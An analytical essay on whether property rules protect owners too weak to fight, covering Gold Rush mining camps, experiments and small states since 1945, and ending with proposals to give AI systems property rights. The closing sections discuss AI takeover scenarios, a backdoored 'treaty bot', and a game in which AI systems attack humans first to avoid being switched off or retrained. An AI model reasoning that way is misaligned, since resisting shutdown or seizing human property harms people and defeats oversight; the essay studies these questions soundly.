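In *The Evolution of Property Rights*, Krier (2008) contrasts two theories of how rising values affect property rules. If people design the rules together, rising values should lead them to create rules, because they have more to gain from them. If property is a convention like the bourgeois strategy, rising values should threaten it, because V increases and C may not. Both seem to have happened at Nevada City. The informal rule of first possession broke down as the ground became more valuable, and the miners then agreed on another rule and enforced it together.

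A miners' meeting typically began with a quarrel between neighbours. In one camp, two miners' diggings came too close to each other, and friends of one of them called everybody together. The miners elected a chairman, set the boundaries of a district about three miles by two, and fixed the size of a claim. Each man marked his claim with wooden stakes and often added a notice. One notice warned that "shotgun amendments" backed up the district's law. If a miner worked his claim on the required number of days, the others would help him drive off "jumpers", who tried to take over other people's claims. Anyone could take a claim whose owner had stopped working it.

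A miner could keep his claim without standing guard over it. At Jackass Gulch, he could hold up to 100 feet square through the dry months, when there was no water for washing gold, if he renewed his notice every ten days. Once there was enough water, he lost the claim after five days' absence, unless he was sick or had another good excuse. Five jurors settled disputes. The other miners respected a claim while its owner was away, so this was ownership and not just possession.

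A man too ill to work was probably too ill to fight, so the exception for sickness gave him the camp's help when he could not protect himself. Even a selfish miner had reason to want the exception, because he could fall ill too. Vanderschraaf's example of workers who support a sick colleague is similar.

### What each man could take by force

The miners set the terms of every agreement in Umbeck's collection by majority vote. He observed that without an agreement, violence would have decided who got what, and a majority would always have won if the miners were about equally good at shooting. On this view, everybody could predict the result of a battle, and a vote produced the same result without the fighting.

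Umbeck developed the idea into a general theory, published in 1981 as *Might Makes Rights*. He argued that a division of land can last only if each man gets at least as much as he could expect to gain by fighting for more. Guns made the miners roughly equal in their ability to use force, so their claims should have been roughly equal in value.

In a simple example, with figures that are not Umbeck's, two equally strong miners want the same 100 feet of riverbank. If they fought, each would end up with half but lose the equivalent of 10 feet in the fighting. Each will therefore accept any agreement that gives him at least 40 feet, whether the division is equal or gives one miner 60 feet and the other 40. Equal force limits how unequal the shares can be, but it does not make them exactly equal.

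Now suppose that one man is much stronger and would take 90 feet in a fight, leaving the other 10. Each would lose the equivalent of 10 feet by fighting, so the stronger man will insist on at least 80, and the weaker man has no reason to fight even if he gets nothing. The weaker man may still get as much as 20 feet, because the stronger man also wants to avoid a fight. If the stronger man lost nothing by fighting, he would insist on 90 feet, and the weaker man could get 10 at most. Against such an opponent, an owner certain to lose everything in a fight would get nothing.

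The camp agreements fit the theory fairly well. Each district set one maximum claim size for everybody, though the size varied greatly between districts. Miners at Kelsey adjusted the limit for the quality of the ground. Their code of 1856 allowed 9,000 square feet of ground that others had worked, but only 5,000 in a newly discovered ravine. We would expect this if the miners were trying to equalise the value of claims rather than their area.

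Other rules are harder to explain by force. At Kelsey the discoverer of new ground got a second claim, although finding gold did not make him better able to defend it. The other miners may have wanted to encourage exploration, or they may have thought he deserved the extra claim.

On one river bar, newcomers greatly outnumbered the men who already held claims. They called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to 40 feet, and the owners could not stop them. This is the only case Umbeck found in which outsiders outnumbered a whole district. But the newcomers let miners choose claims in the order in which they had arrived, so the original owners chose first. When the claims ran out, a large crowd of men still had none. Force explains why the owners had to give up land, but not why the crowd let them keep 40 feet each or why arriving early still counted.

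### Fairness, expectations and claim jumping

Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that earlier accounts of the camps ignored the miners' culture. Miners had to agree on one of many possible rules, and they settled on solutions that each expected the others to think of, such as equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. Because the miners thought the resulting rules were fair, they were willing to defend them.

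In the riverbank example, force alone leaves any length between 40 and 60 feet possible, but a shared idea of equality settles on 50. The belief that work should be rewarded could explain the discoverer's extra claim, and respect for property could explain why the crowd on the river bar let earlier arrivals choose first. Zerbe and Anderson's argument also matters for weak owners, since men who defend a rule because they think it is fair may defend it for somebody who could not have fought for it himself.

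The legal scholar McDowell compared gold rushes and concluded that the form of surface claims depended less on local culture than on how near the gold was to the surface. Individual claims generally appeared where one man could reach the gold with little equipment. This helps explain why miners had individual claims, but not why they thought a discoverer should have two.

*Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* uses eyewitness accounts to test Sugden's theory that people often follow rules simply to avoid dangerous confrontations. It concludes that the miners' property system was stable because miners could reasonably expect other claim holders to stand up for their rights. Disputes went to arbitrators, and both sides accepted the result. If this is right, the system was close to the bourgeois strategy, and a claim holder who obviously could not stand up for himself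 would have been vulnerable unless others stood up for him.

Scholars also disagree about how secure miners' claims were. Umbeck points out that miners sold claims for thousands of dollars and spent heavily on ditches that might not pay for months or years, which they would hardly have done if they had expected to lose their claims. But according to Clay and Wright, in *Gold Rush Legacy*, claim jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured a jumper who would put the ground to use sooner. *Order Without Law* describes the gold rush as a race for a few very rich deposits, in which the codes dealt as much with the rights of jumpers as with those of holders. The result was constant insecurity and litigation.

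These accounts are partly compatible. A miner who worked his claim as the code required could be safe enough to invest in it, while one who left it idle was not, so much claim jumping may have followed the rules. But a miner with nobody to speak for him would have found it harder to prove that he had been sick, or away for four days and not six.

### Miners outside the agreement

A Mexican or Chinese miner with a revolver was as dangerous as anyone else with one. His chance of losing a fight, w, might have been about one half against a single claim jumper, but it was close to 1 against a whole camp. His safety therefore depended on whether the camp would help him and whether it wanted his claim for its own members.

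In 1850 the new state of California began charging foreign miners $20 a month for the right to dig, and those who did not pay could lose their place in the mines. Umbeck reports that an average miner earned about $20 a day in the autumn of 1848, but by 1850 the goldfields were far more crowded. Thousands of Mexican and Chilean miners left the southern goldfields that year. Some left because of the tax and others because armed Americans drove them out, but no reliable count of either group exists.

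The legislature repealed the tax within a year and brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month. Umbeck thinks only the original $20 charge was an important constraint on foreign miners. He may be right about the cost, but a licence did not guarantee that anybody would protect its holder.

Chinese miners paid most of the later tax, but the courts gave them little protection. In *People v. Hall* (1854), the California Supreme Court overturned a white man's conviction for murdering a Chinese miner, Ling Sing, ruling that Chinese witnesses could not testify against a white person. A white claim jumper therefore had little reason to fear the courts if only Chinese miners had seen him. The ruling lowered K, the penalty a taker faces from people other than the owner.

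Some camps excluded people openly. Miners in the Columbia district barred Asians and Pacific islanders from mining there, and penalised anyone who sold them a claim. In 1866 Congress opened the mineral lands, but only to citizens and to immigrants who had declared that they intended to become citizens. Chinese immigrants could not become citizens, because federal law then allowed only white immigrants to naturalise.

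Respect for claims mostly failed to protect these miners because other miners, legislators and judges made rules that deliberately left them out. But sometimes a foreigner had paid for his licence, or had bought a claim where the code allowed it, and jumpers drove him off anyway. In both cases he lacked the group of armed neighbours who protected a sick American by treating an attack on the American's claim as a breach of their own agreement.

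The exclusions also reveal a weakness in the theory of force. Suppose 100 equally armed miners share 1,500 feet of riverbank, or 15 feet each. Any 51 of them could drive out the other 49 and have about 29 feet each. The theory does not explain which 51 would do this, or why they would stop there, since 26 of them could then drive out the other 25. In practice the majority often excluded miners by nationality and race and gave everyone else equal claims, seemingly because of ideas about who belonged. The shared culture that Zerbe and Anderson describe could therefore protect weak miners whom the others regarded as equals, while making it easier to unite against those they did not.

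### Adults who can take from one another

Laboratory experiments can remove courts and neighbours. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) built a virtual world in which participants moved characters around to gather food. They could exchange the food for cash and fight one another over it. The food was spread evenly in one condition and clustered in patches in the other.

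When the food was in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win a fight. This advantage disappeared when the food was spread evenly, and costly fights were rare. Miners in California similarly moved on while gold was plentiful and turned to ownership when they began to crowd together. But the fact that first arrivals had an advantage on average does not show that a clearly weaker first arrival could keep a patch.

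Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, had 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, play the hawk-dove game itself. They played 30 rounds in groups of six, with opponents randomly drawn from the group each round, and could not talk to one another. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro. If both players chose hawk, each lost 25 tokens. If both chose dove, they shared the prize but each paid 10 tokens. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession". The experiment varied how the two players differed before they chose.

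| Difference between the players | What happened |
|---|---|
| One received the tokens at random | Owners usually kept them, but coordination was somewhat weaker |
| One earned the tokens by working faster at a simple task | Owners usually kept them, and were the most willing to fight |
| One found the tokens first | Owners usually kept them |
| One found a hidden code first and received a colour, but no tokens | The finder usually got the tokens |
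| Each received a colour at random | No clear rule developed |

In the basic model all these labels should work equally well, but random colours did not. Possession never led players to settle on the anti-bourgeois rule. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have learned to respect property long before the experiment, so the results do not show that the preference for owners is innate.

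Owners were more willing to fight for tokens they had earned than for tokens they had received by chance. Intruders rarely attacked in either case, and did so at about the same rate. Owners' greater willingness to fight would not protect them from an intruder who was sure to win.

Fabbri and colleagues did not vary the players' strength. The loss of 25 tokens is the average result of an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 100, so w, the intruder's chance of winning, was in effect always 0.5. At these stakes, respect should remain stable until w reaches two thirds. At three quarters, an intruder would gain 12.5 tokens on average by attacking an owner who fought back. An experiment that gave intruders such an advantage would show whether people still respect ownership when they could expect to gain by attacking.

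The closest experiment to such a test used a shared pool rather than individual property. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes how Cox and colleagues divided 280 people into groups of four in 2011. In some groups all four had the same powers, while in others one player, the "king", could take everything left in the pool. Having a king destroyed the cooperation that people managed under equal rules, presumably because they saw little point in leaving money where one player could take it all. The miners, by contrast, invested in ditches for claims that they expected to keep. People who cannot defend their property can therefore lose out even before anybody takes it, because they have less reason to invest in it.

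Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, draws on experiments in which eight people produced goods, could take one another's, and could discuss what they were doing. He objects to economists who define a property right as the ability to use a thing, since a thug who steals a bag has that ability too. In his view, a rule of property comes from a shared sense of what is right, and people put the rule into words when somebody violates it. This is close to Zerbe and Anderson's view of the camps and raises the question of whether that sense of right can restrain someone who has nothing to fear.

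Some experiments put adults in the position of the apes and children who could take without a fight. Fabbri and colleagues note that people who can take money from a passive owner still hold back to some extent. *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* (2014) reports a study in which some participants had to either take a stranger's 30-cent fee, leaving themselves with 60 cents, or give the stranger their own, leaving themselves with nothing. From this and related experiments, the study concluded that a substantial proportion of people cared more about the other person's payoff than about their own. However, participants facing this choice could keep at most 60 cents, while a rich gold claim could bring thousands of dollars.

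## Small states since 1945: borders that weak governments could not defend

International borders are a property convention among very unequal owners. In international law, a state's territory is equivalent to its government's property, and a border separates one government's property from another's. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, Jackson and Rosberg (1982) asked how this convention could protect owners as weak as the forty-odd states south of the Sahara.

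By the summer of 1981, more than 41 coups had succeeded in 22 of these countries, and several governments had lost control of large areas to rivals. When rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and again in 1978, the army could not stop them, and President Mobutu had to ask Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States for help. Yet no state in the region had lost territory to another country or broken up against its government's wishes.

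Jackson and Rosberg distinguish between controlling territory and having other states recognise it as yours, which is much like the difference between possession and ownership. Rebels in Biafra and Katanga held large areas for long periods, but Nigeria and the Congo never lost their title to them. South Africa set up nominally independent "homelands" such as the Transkei, which functioned about as well as some African states, but no other country recognised them. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, was a recognised state because it had gained its independence from Britain. It could not have resisted annexation. South African soldiers raided its capital in 1982, but South Africa never annexed it.

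Eritrea (1993) and South Sudan (2011) became independent after long civil wars, each with the consent of the government it was leaving.

African governments had good reason to respect one another's borders. Almost every country contained ethnic groups that wanted their own state or had relatives across a border, so a government that claimed its neighbour's land invited similar claims against itself. In 1963 these governments founded the Organization of African Unity and accepted the borders that the colonial powers had drawn. This resembles the bourgeois strategy among animals that are owners in some contests and intruders in others, since each government was an owner on one side of a border and a possible intruder on the other.

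Military weakness does not explain every case in which an African government left its neighbour's land alone. Jackson and Rosberg point out that Tanzania's army invaded Uganda and overthrew its dictator, Idi Amin, in 1979. Tanzania kept none of Uganda's land, although it could have taken some.

Much stronger countries also left these borders alone, and fear of similar claims does not explain why. Jackson and Rosberg observe that outside powers usually intervened at a government's invitation, and sometimes defended the existing borders. When Somalia seized Ethiopia's Ogaden region in 1977, the Soviet Union switched its military support from Somalia to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then drove the Somali army out with Soviet and Cuban help, but did not invade Somalia. The Soviet Union may have cared more about gaining a larger ally than about the border, but Somalia still lost its main supplier of weapons.

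### Fewer conquered states, but many small seizures

The principle that states should not use force to change the borders between them is usually called the territorial integrity norm, after Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). Governments wrote it into the Covenant of the League of Nations after the First World War and into the United Nations Charter after the Second. Zacher found that attempts to take territory by coercion had declined markedly over the following half century.

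Fazal (2007), in *State Death*, studied the most extreme losses, in which a state "dies" by formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Violent state deaths almost ceased after 1945, whereas at the old rate another 27 states would have disappeared by 2026, even without allowing for the larger number of states.

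Fazal's measure of state death differs from a measure of conquest. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States claimed no land in either. A state can also lose a province to conquest and survive.

Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival, and location mattered more. The states most likely to die were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, so leaving it alone was risky. Rivalry between two neighbors can therefore make a weak owner less safe, even if neither neighbor has much use for the land.

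Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, counted only four attempts to conquer a whole state: North Korea attacked South Korea in 1950, North Vietnam took South Vietnam and Indonesia took East Timor in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Attempts to seize part of a state have remained common, and have been far more frequent than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a strategy known as the fait accompli. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

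Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends this work to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 (summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman*, 2026). Small seizures continued throughout the period.

Owning something of little value helps a weak owner only if an attacker would lose as much by taking it as by taking something more valuable. Suppose a whole country is worth 100 to its neighbour, but taking it would start a war in which the neighbour would lose 150. An empty island may be worth only 2. If nobody will fight for the island and the neighbour expects to lose only 1 from protests, it gains by taking the island, though it would lose by taking the country, and it can then do the same with another island.

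Altman concludes that states avoid war more than they avoid taking territory. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also doubts that a territorial integrity norm explains the decline in conquest. Peace treaties and declarations of war have declined too, and other governments often refuse to recognise changes made by war. If states reject war itself, a weak owner is safest when nobody can take its land without going to war.

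*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (Lemke 2025) questions whether the norm against conquest protected the weakest states at all. Lemke studied the developing world and included "territorial contenders", such as Somaliland, which control territory without recognition from other states. State death became less likely after 1945 only for these contenders, which a norm between sovereign states should not cover. Fazal's result for sovereign states disappeared once Lemke left out the developed world. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says more cautiously in a note on Lemke's book that death rates seem to have fallen more for contenders than for sovereign states.

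The comparison is difficult in Africa because there were few earlier state deaths to count. Ethiopia and Liberia were the only states south of the Sahara to escape colonial rule. Still, Lemke's result makes the worldwide decline weak evidence about the states least able to defend themselves.

### Why strong states hold back

Several changes that might discourage conquest happened at about the same time. In 1945 the United Nations Charter banned conquest, and the United States became the strongest power and used the first nuclear weapons. World trade grew rapidly in the following decades. A simple comparison of the periods before and after 1945 cannot separate the effects of these changes, but they would protect a weak state in different ways.

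| Explanation | Why a strong state might hold back | When a weak state would still be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A shared norm | Its leaders think conquest is wrong, or expect others to punish it | Its leaders do not count the victim as a real state |
| Stronger states intervene | It expects to lose a war or valuable trade | Nobody strong enough cares about the victim |
| Nuclear weapons and alliances | A small war could become a disastrous one | The attacker has nuclear weapons and the victim has no such ally |
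| Land is worth less | It can buy what it would once have had to conquer | It wants the land for prestige or security |
| Other weak states defend the rule | It would lose their votes and cooperation | It does not need either |

The evidence on the norm is mixed. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) measured the norm's strength over two centuries by the treaties that states had signed. General guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, but treaties that banned only violent gains were associated with more. Pressure from other states that had accepted the norm had stronger effects than the treaties did directly. This suggests that the norm works partly by raising the outside cost, K. However, states may also sign such treaties because they already expect conflict.

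Condemnation by itself seems to do a conqueror little harm. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009) found that other governments had not condemned most conquests since the Second World War, and had openly accepted about as many as they condemned. It concluded that fear of condemnation probably has little effect on decisions about whether to conquer. But these findings cover only conquests that went ahead. They leave out any governments that decided not to invade because they expected a strong reaction, just as counts of animal contests leave out intruders that retreat without a fight.

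A norm also protects only those whom strong states accept as owners. Goettlich (2025) argues in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that European law already placed meaningful limits on conquest in the nineteenth century, when Europeans were colonising most of Africa. Jackson and Rosberg note that Europeans at that time admitted other states to their system only if those states met a European "standard of civilization".

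Fazal reports that African and Asian countries with only trade agreements were more likely to die than countries where colonial powers had opened consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never sent them diplomatic missions. The pattern may show that recognition protected states, or that Britain did not bother with embassies in places it already hoped to rule. Like the foreign miners in California, these states had holdings that powerful neighbours did not feel bound to respect.

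Lower returns on land could protect even an owner that nobody recognises, because a taker has no reason to seize land it does not want. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, cites evidence that states make fewer territorial claims if they are economically developed or depend less on natural resources. But the land's value does not explain many recent seizures, and even a barren island can be worth taking for other reasons. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that since 1945 states have more often taken territory "to be seen seizing it", partly because officers hope to advance their careers.

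Old borders are also very stable. Schultz finds that neighbours rarely start a new territorial dispute after two decades without one. When a border is settled, people know which laws apply, which police to call and where to pay taxes, so both sides lose if its position becomes uncertain. This shared interest need not depend on equal strength, although borders may also last because neither neighbour ever wanted to move them.

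The protection usually covers a state's land but not its independence. Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government, but the Soviet Union claimed no Hungarian territory. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed some disputed islands. A strong state that can choose its neighbour's government may get most of what it wants without the drawbacks of annexation.

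Secure borders do not always benefit the people inside them. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili's argument that leaders who need not fear invasion can neglect their states. Mobutu could enrich himself in Zaire partly because he did not need a strong army to guard the border.

### Kuwait: outsiders drive the taker out

In August 1990 the Iraqi army overran Kuwait within two days. Kuwait had no chance of winning, so w was close to 1, and its oil made V very large. Kuwait had no defence treaty with the United States. Iraq declared Kuwait part of its territory. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions and later authorised the use of force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Iraq stayed, and a US-led coalition drove it out in six weeks of war. Iraq eventually paid about $52 billion in compensation.

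Invading Kuwait turned out to cost Iraq more than Kuwait was worth, but Iraq had invaded anyway. A taker is deterred only by a cost it expects. Suppose Kuwait was worth 100 to Iraq, and a war with the coalition would cost Iraq 300, including the loss of Kuwait. Invading would still look worthwhile if Iraq thought the chance of such a war was less than one in three. The later threat of force did not persuade Iraq to leave either, perhaps because Saddam Hussein doubted it or because he thought a retreat would weaken him at home.

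Fazal argues that the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the norm against conquest as well as restoring Kuwait's independence. The war showed other governments that outsiders might fight for a small state. But the coalition also had reasons to fight that were unrelated to protecting small states in general, since Iraq's army threatened Saudi Arabia and much of the world's oil.

East Timor was equally unable to resist when Indonesia invaded in 1975. No coalition came to its aid, and Indonesia held it for 24 years. East Timor had less to offer a rescuer, and Indonesia was a useful Cold War partner for Western governments. However, East Timor had declared independence from Portugal only nine days before the invasion, and few governments had recognised it. A norm that covers only recognised states could therefore also explain the difference.

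### Ukraine: an owner that could fight

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 almost without fighting. Western governments responded with sanctions, and in 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Fazal calls the response to the seizure of Crimea relatively weak and thinks it probably emboldened Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. That is plausible but hard to test, because Putin had said as early as 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state", and he might have invaded after a stronger response too.

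In 2022, outsiders imposed unprecedented sanctions on Russia, which raised K, and sent Ukraine weapons, which made it better able to fight and so lowered w. The prospect of these measures had not prevented the invasion, and Ukraine resisted much more strongly than Putin seems to have expected. Ukraine's survival depended heavily on its own army, so it is poor evidence about owners that cannot defend themselves. It does show that a taker may attack when it underestimates both the owner's strength and the penalties outsiders will impose.

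Resistance can also matter after a defeat. Fazal reports that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. A beaten population may therefore still hurt its conqueror over time, which a model of a single fight leaves out.

No coalition sent armies to Ukraine as one had to Kuwait. Russia was far more powerful than Iraq and had nuclear weapons, and Fazal thought that protecting Ukraine's sovereignty was probably not worth a third world war. In general, the strength that lets a taker overwhelm an owner also makes it dangerous for others to intervene, so K may be lowest when the owner most needs it to be high.

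Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them up after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have made the weapons usable, so nobody knows whether keeping them would have prevented the invasion. Russia broke the promise, which did not oblige Britain or the United States to fight.

### New claims on weaker states

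After returning to office in 2025, President Trump suggested that Ukraine should give up territory to end the war. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warned that other powers might be more tempted to conquer if Russia kept Ukrainian land, particularly if other countries recognised the transfer. Recognition would set an example and also make the land more valuable to Russia by removing legal doubt over trade and investment there.

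Trump also mused about annexing Canada and Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Canada and Denmark both belong to NATO, and the United States is by far its strongest member. Neither could expect to win a war against the United States, the ally they would normally call on for help. They would have to rely on other deterrents, such as the prospect of the United States losing trade, military cooperation and the trust of its remaining allies.

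Schultz describes other territorial claims that could test the rule. Venezuela claims two thirds of Guyana, and China has recently expanded its claims against Bhutan. China also claims Taiwan, which is much better armed than Guyana or Bhutan. Schultz cites an experiment in which Chinese respondents were more likely to call force against Taiwan morally justified after researchers prompted them to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This suggests one conquest can make another seem more acceptable, though public approval is only one influence on whether a government attacks.

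Schultz nevertheless thinks a general return to conquest is unlikely. Of all pairs of neighbouring states in 2025, 80 per cent had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs, or 7 per cent, had a current dispute in which one side had used or threatened force in the previous two decades. The United States might also defend Guyana even if it abandoned Ukraine, because it has different interests in each country and Venezuela is a much weaker opponent than Russia.

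These figures are reassuring about most borders, but they are less useful for judging the risk to a small state whose powerful neighbour already wants more land. A border can stay peaceful for decades because the stronger side is satisfied, and the weaker side may have no way to keep it satisfied.

### Protectors as strong as the taker

Unlike Hume's weak creatures, small states have possible protectors in other states, some of which are at least as strong as the aggressor. The United States could punish Iraq because it could defeat Iraq's army. Protectors also own territory, so they may gain from a rule that keeps borders secure, even when nobody is threatening theirs.

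But strong neighbours can also agree to divide a weak state. Between 1772 and 1795, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves. Each might have protected Poland from the other two, but preferred to take a share. If humans relied on powerful AI systems to protect their property from other AI systems, the same question would arise of whether the systems would protect it or agree to divide it.

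In a simple example, a country worth 90 has three neighbours. Any neighbour that tried to take the whole country against the opposition of the other two would lose 120 in the war, so all three leave it alone. If they agree to divide it equally, each gains 30 and no neighbour is left to oppose them, even though the country is no weaker than before.

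## Proposals to protect humans by giving AI systems property rights

Robin Hanson's *Prefer law to values* (2009) compares people in a future with vastly more capable machines to someone who retires to a foreign country. The retiree may have no work to offer there and no way to defend a house against the neighbours, and mostly needs those neighbours to obey the law.

Hanson, an economist, thought good law mattered more than giving future robots the right values, which most of the experts at a workshop he had recently attended considered very important. People choosing a country to live in, he argued, ask whether they could prosper there and whether anyone would rob them, and seldom check surveys of its inhabitants' values. In his view, once robots no longer needed human skills, people would live on what they owned, and in a much richer world this "retirement income" would keep them comfortably.

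In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson rejected the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems whose values would provably always be benign. He thought it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

Hanson said the comparison with retirement holds only if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. A retired foreigner benefits from police and courts that the local people want for themselves. If robots had a separate law for people, people could lose everything while the robots' property stayed secure. Hanson does not explain in his post why robots would keep to a single law.

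### Why taking from humans might worry other AI systems

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes that AI systems with lasting goals could earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own land or shares. People could own anything except these AI systems. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

An AI system without rights has nothing to lose by rebelling, but one with savings and trading partners depends on the property rule that protects them. If a group of AI systems seized human property, each would have to consider whether its own property might be seized next. They would also have less to buy, because others would work and invest less. These losses are an outside cost, K, so they could protect people who had no chance of winning a fight.

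Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. But the gain would also be small, only about $3,000 for each of the other Americans. Many of them also care about Alaskans, as Assadi acknowledges, and Alaskans would fight.

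Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, to show how much damage a general loss of confidence can do. The government nationalised industry, took farm produce from peasants and abolished private trade. In a February 2026 interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of the collapse. The episode is also weaker evidence about taking from people who no longer produce anything, because the Bolsheviks took from the people whose work fed and supplied the country.

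Filan made a similar objection. Secure property encourages owners to work and invest, but AI systems would gain little by encouraging people whose work had become worthless.

Assadi replied that newer AI systems will keep overtaking older ones. A system that expects to become obsolete and live on its savings has reason to fear a precedent that owners lose everything once they are no longer useful. Even systems that never expect to become obsolete may depend on others that do. If the strongest systems took human property, weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages, which Assadi compares to a general strike.

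This resembles Grafen's point that an intruder is more careful if it may own a territory later. However, an AI system would not be safe when it is old just because it had once spared people. It has reason to hold back only if seizing people's property would change what other systems do.

Assadi also expects property rights to give companies more reason to build AI systems that share their aims, because if a system could keep its wages, the company would recover the cost of training it only if the system chose to pay. Filan objected that a company able to build such systems could train them to do whatever it wanted, which would make property rights less important. Assadi agreed that property rights would add much less if such training always worked, but expects the values of later systems to drift.

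### Three rules that would leave humans out

Assadi's argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule. The essay considers three alternatives.

One case is a single superintelligent system that holds property. It could do everything for itself and would have nobody to reassure. Assadi thinks such a system is unlikely to emerge because that would probably require software to improve extremely fast. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, progress speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Assadi gives about even odds that recent AI research has met this condition, but expects lower returns if AI systems had to improve without new chips or outside data. Assadi therefore estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of runaway improvement, but calls the underlying data extremely noisy. Without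 runaway improvement, AI systems would spend a long time working alongside people and acquiring property under human law.

AI systems might also limit property to those that can coordinate at a superhuman level. If these systems could act as one, they would not need property rules to settle disputes among themselves. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or cannot commit to keeping a promise. The parties could jointly design a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

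A gap in skill does not always lead to theft. Amazon has far more advanced legal and software systems than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his property. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ice cream seller can turn to courts and police that Amazon does not control.

The last alternative is that only AI systems hold property, simply because they are AI. Assadi points out that most natural divisions do not lead to war, and asks why AI systems would not form coalitions with people, or rival coalitions of their own. Denying AI systems rights would make the division between them and humans more obvious. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when the country's ruler ordered all the French there killed.

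In the interview, Assadi conceded that property rights would not restrain a single AI system, or a tightly coordinated society of them, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer depended on it. Assadi's personal guess was that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 per cent even if AI systems had rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

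### Trade as a reason not to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend similar rights for a different reason. They treat AI systems as a single player facing humanity, so their argument does not require AI systems to worry about one another.

Some proponents of AI property rights argue that present law gives both humans and AI systems reason to attack. An AI company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the law lets it do so because it owns the system. A system that can foresee this has reason to strike first. In the table, the first figure is the payoff to AI systems and the second is the payoff to humans.

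| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An attack here is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each by leaving one another alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

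Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is never the better choice, so a peaceful convention can last only if the payoffs change. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, holding back is sometimes better when C exceeds V. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and chose theirs partly because a prisoner's dilemma is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve.

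The threat of punishment would not deter AI systems from harming people, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Under the payoffs they assume, people could give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat AI systems better. The AI systems would then get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, and people would still get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone.

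This solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought the attacker only 3,999, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI systems obedient, leaving themselves at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the systems alone, but the systems would then gain by attacking. AI systems might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

Contracts between people and AI systems could work better than a promise not to destroy humanity, which no court could enforce once somebody had broken it. Both sides gain from a contract, and a court could enforce it. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a new vaccine. Property rights would let AI systems keep what they earned. Tort rights would let them sue anyone who damaged them, so people could not use threats to force terms on them.

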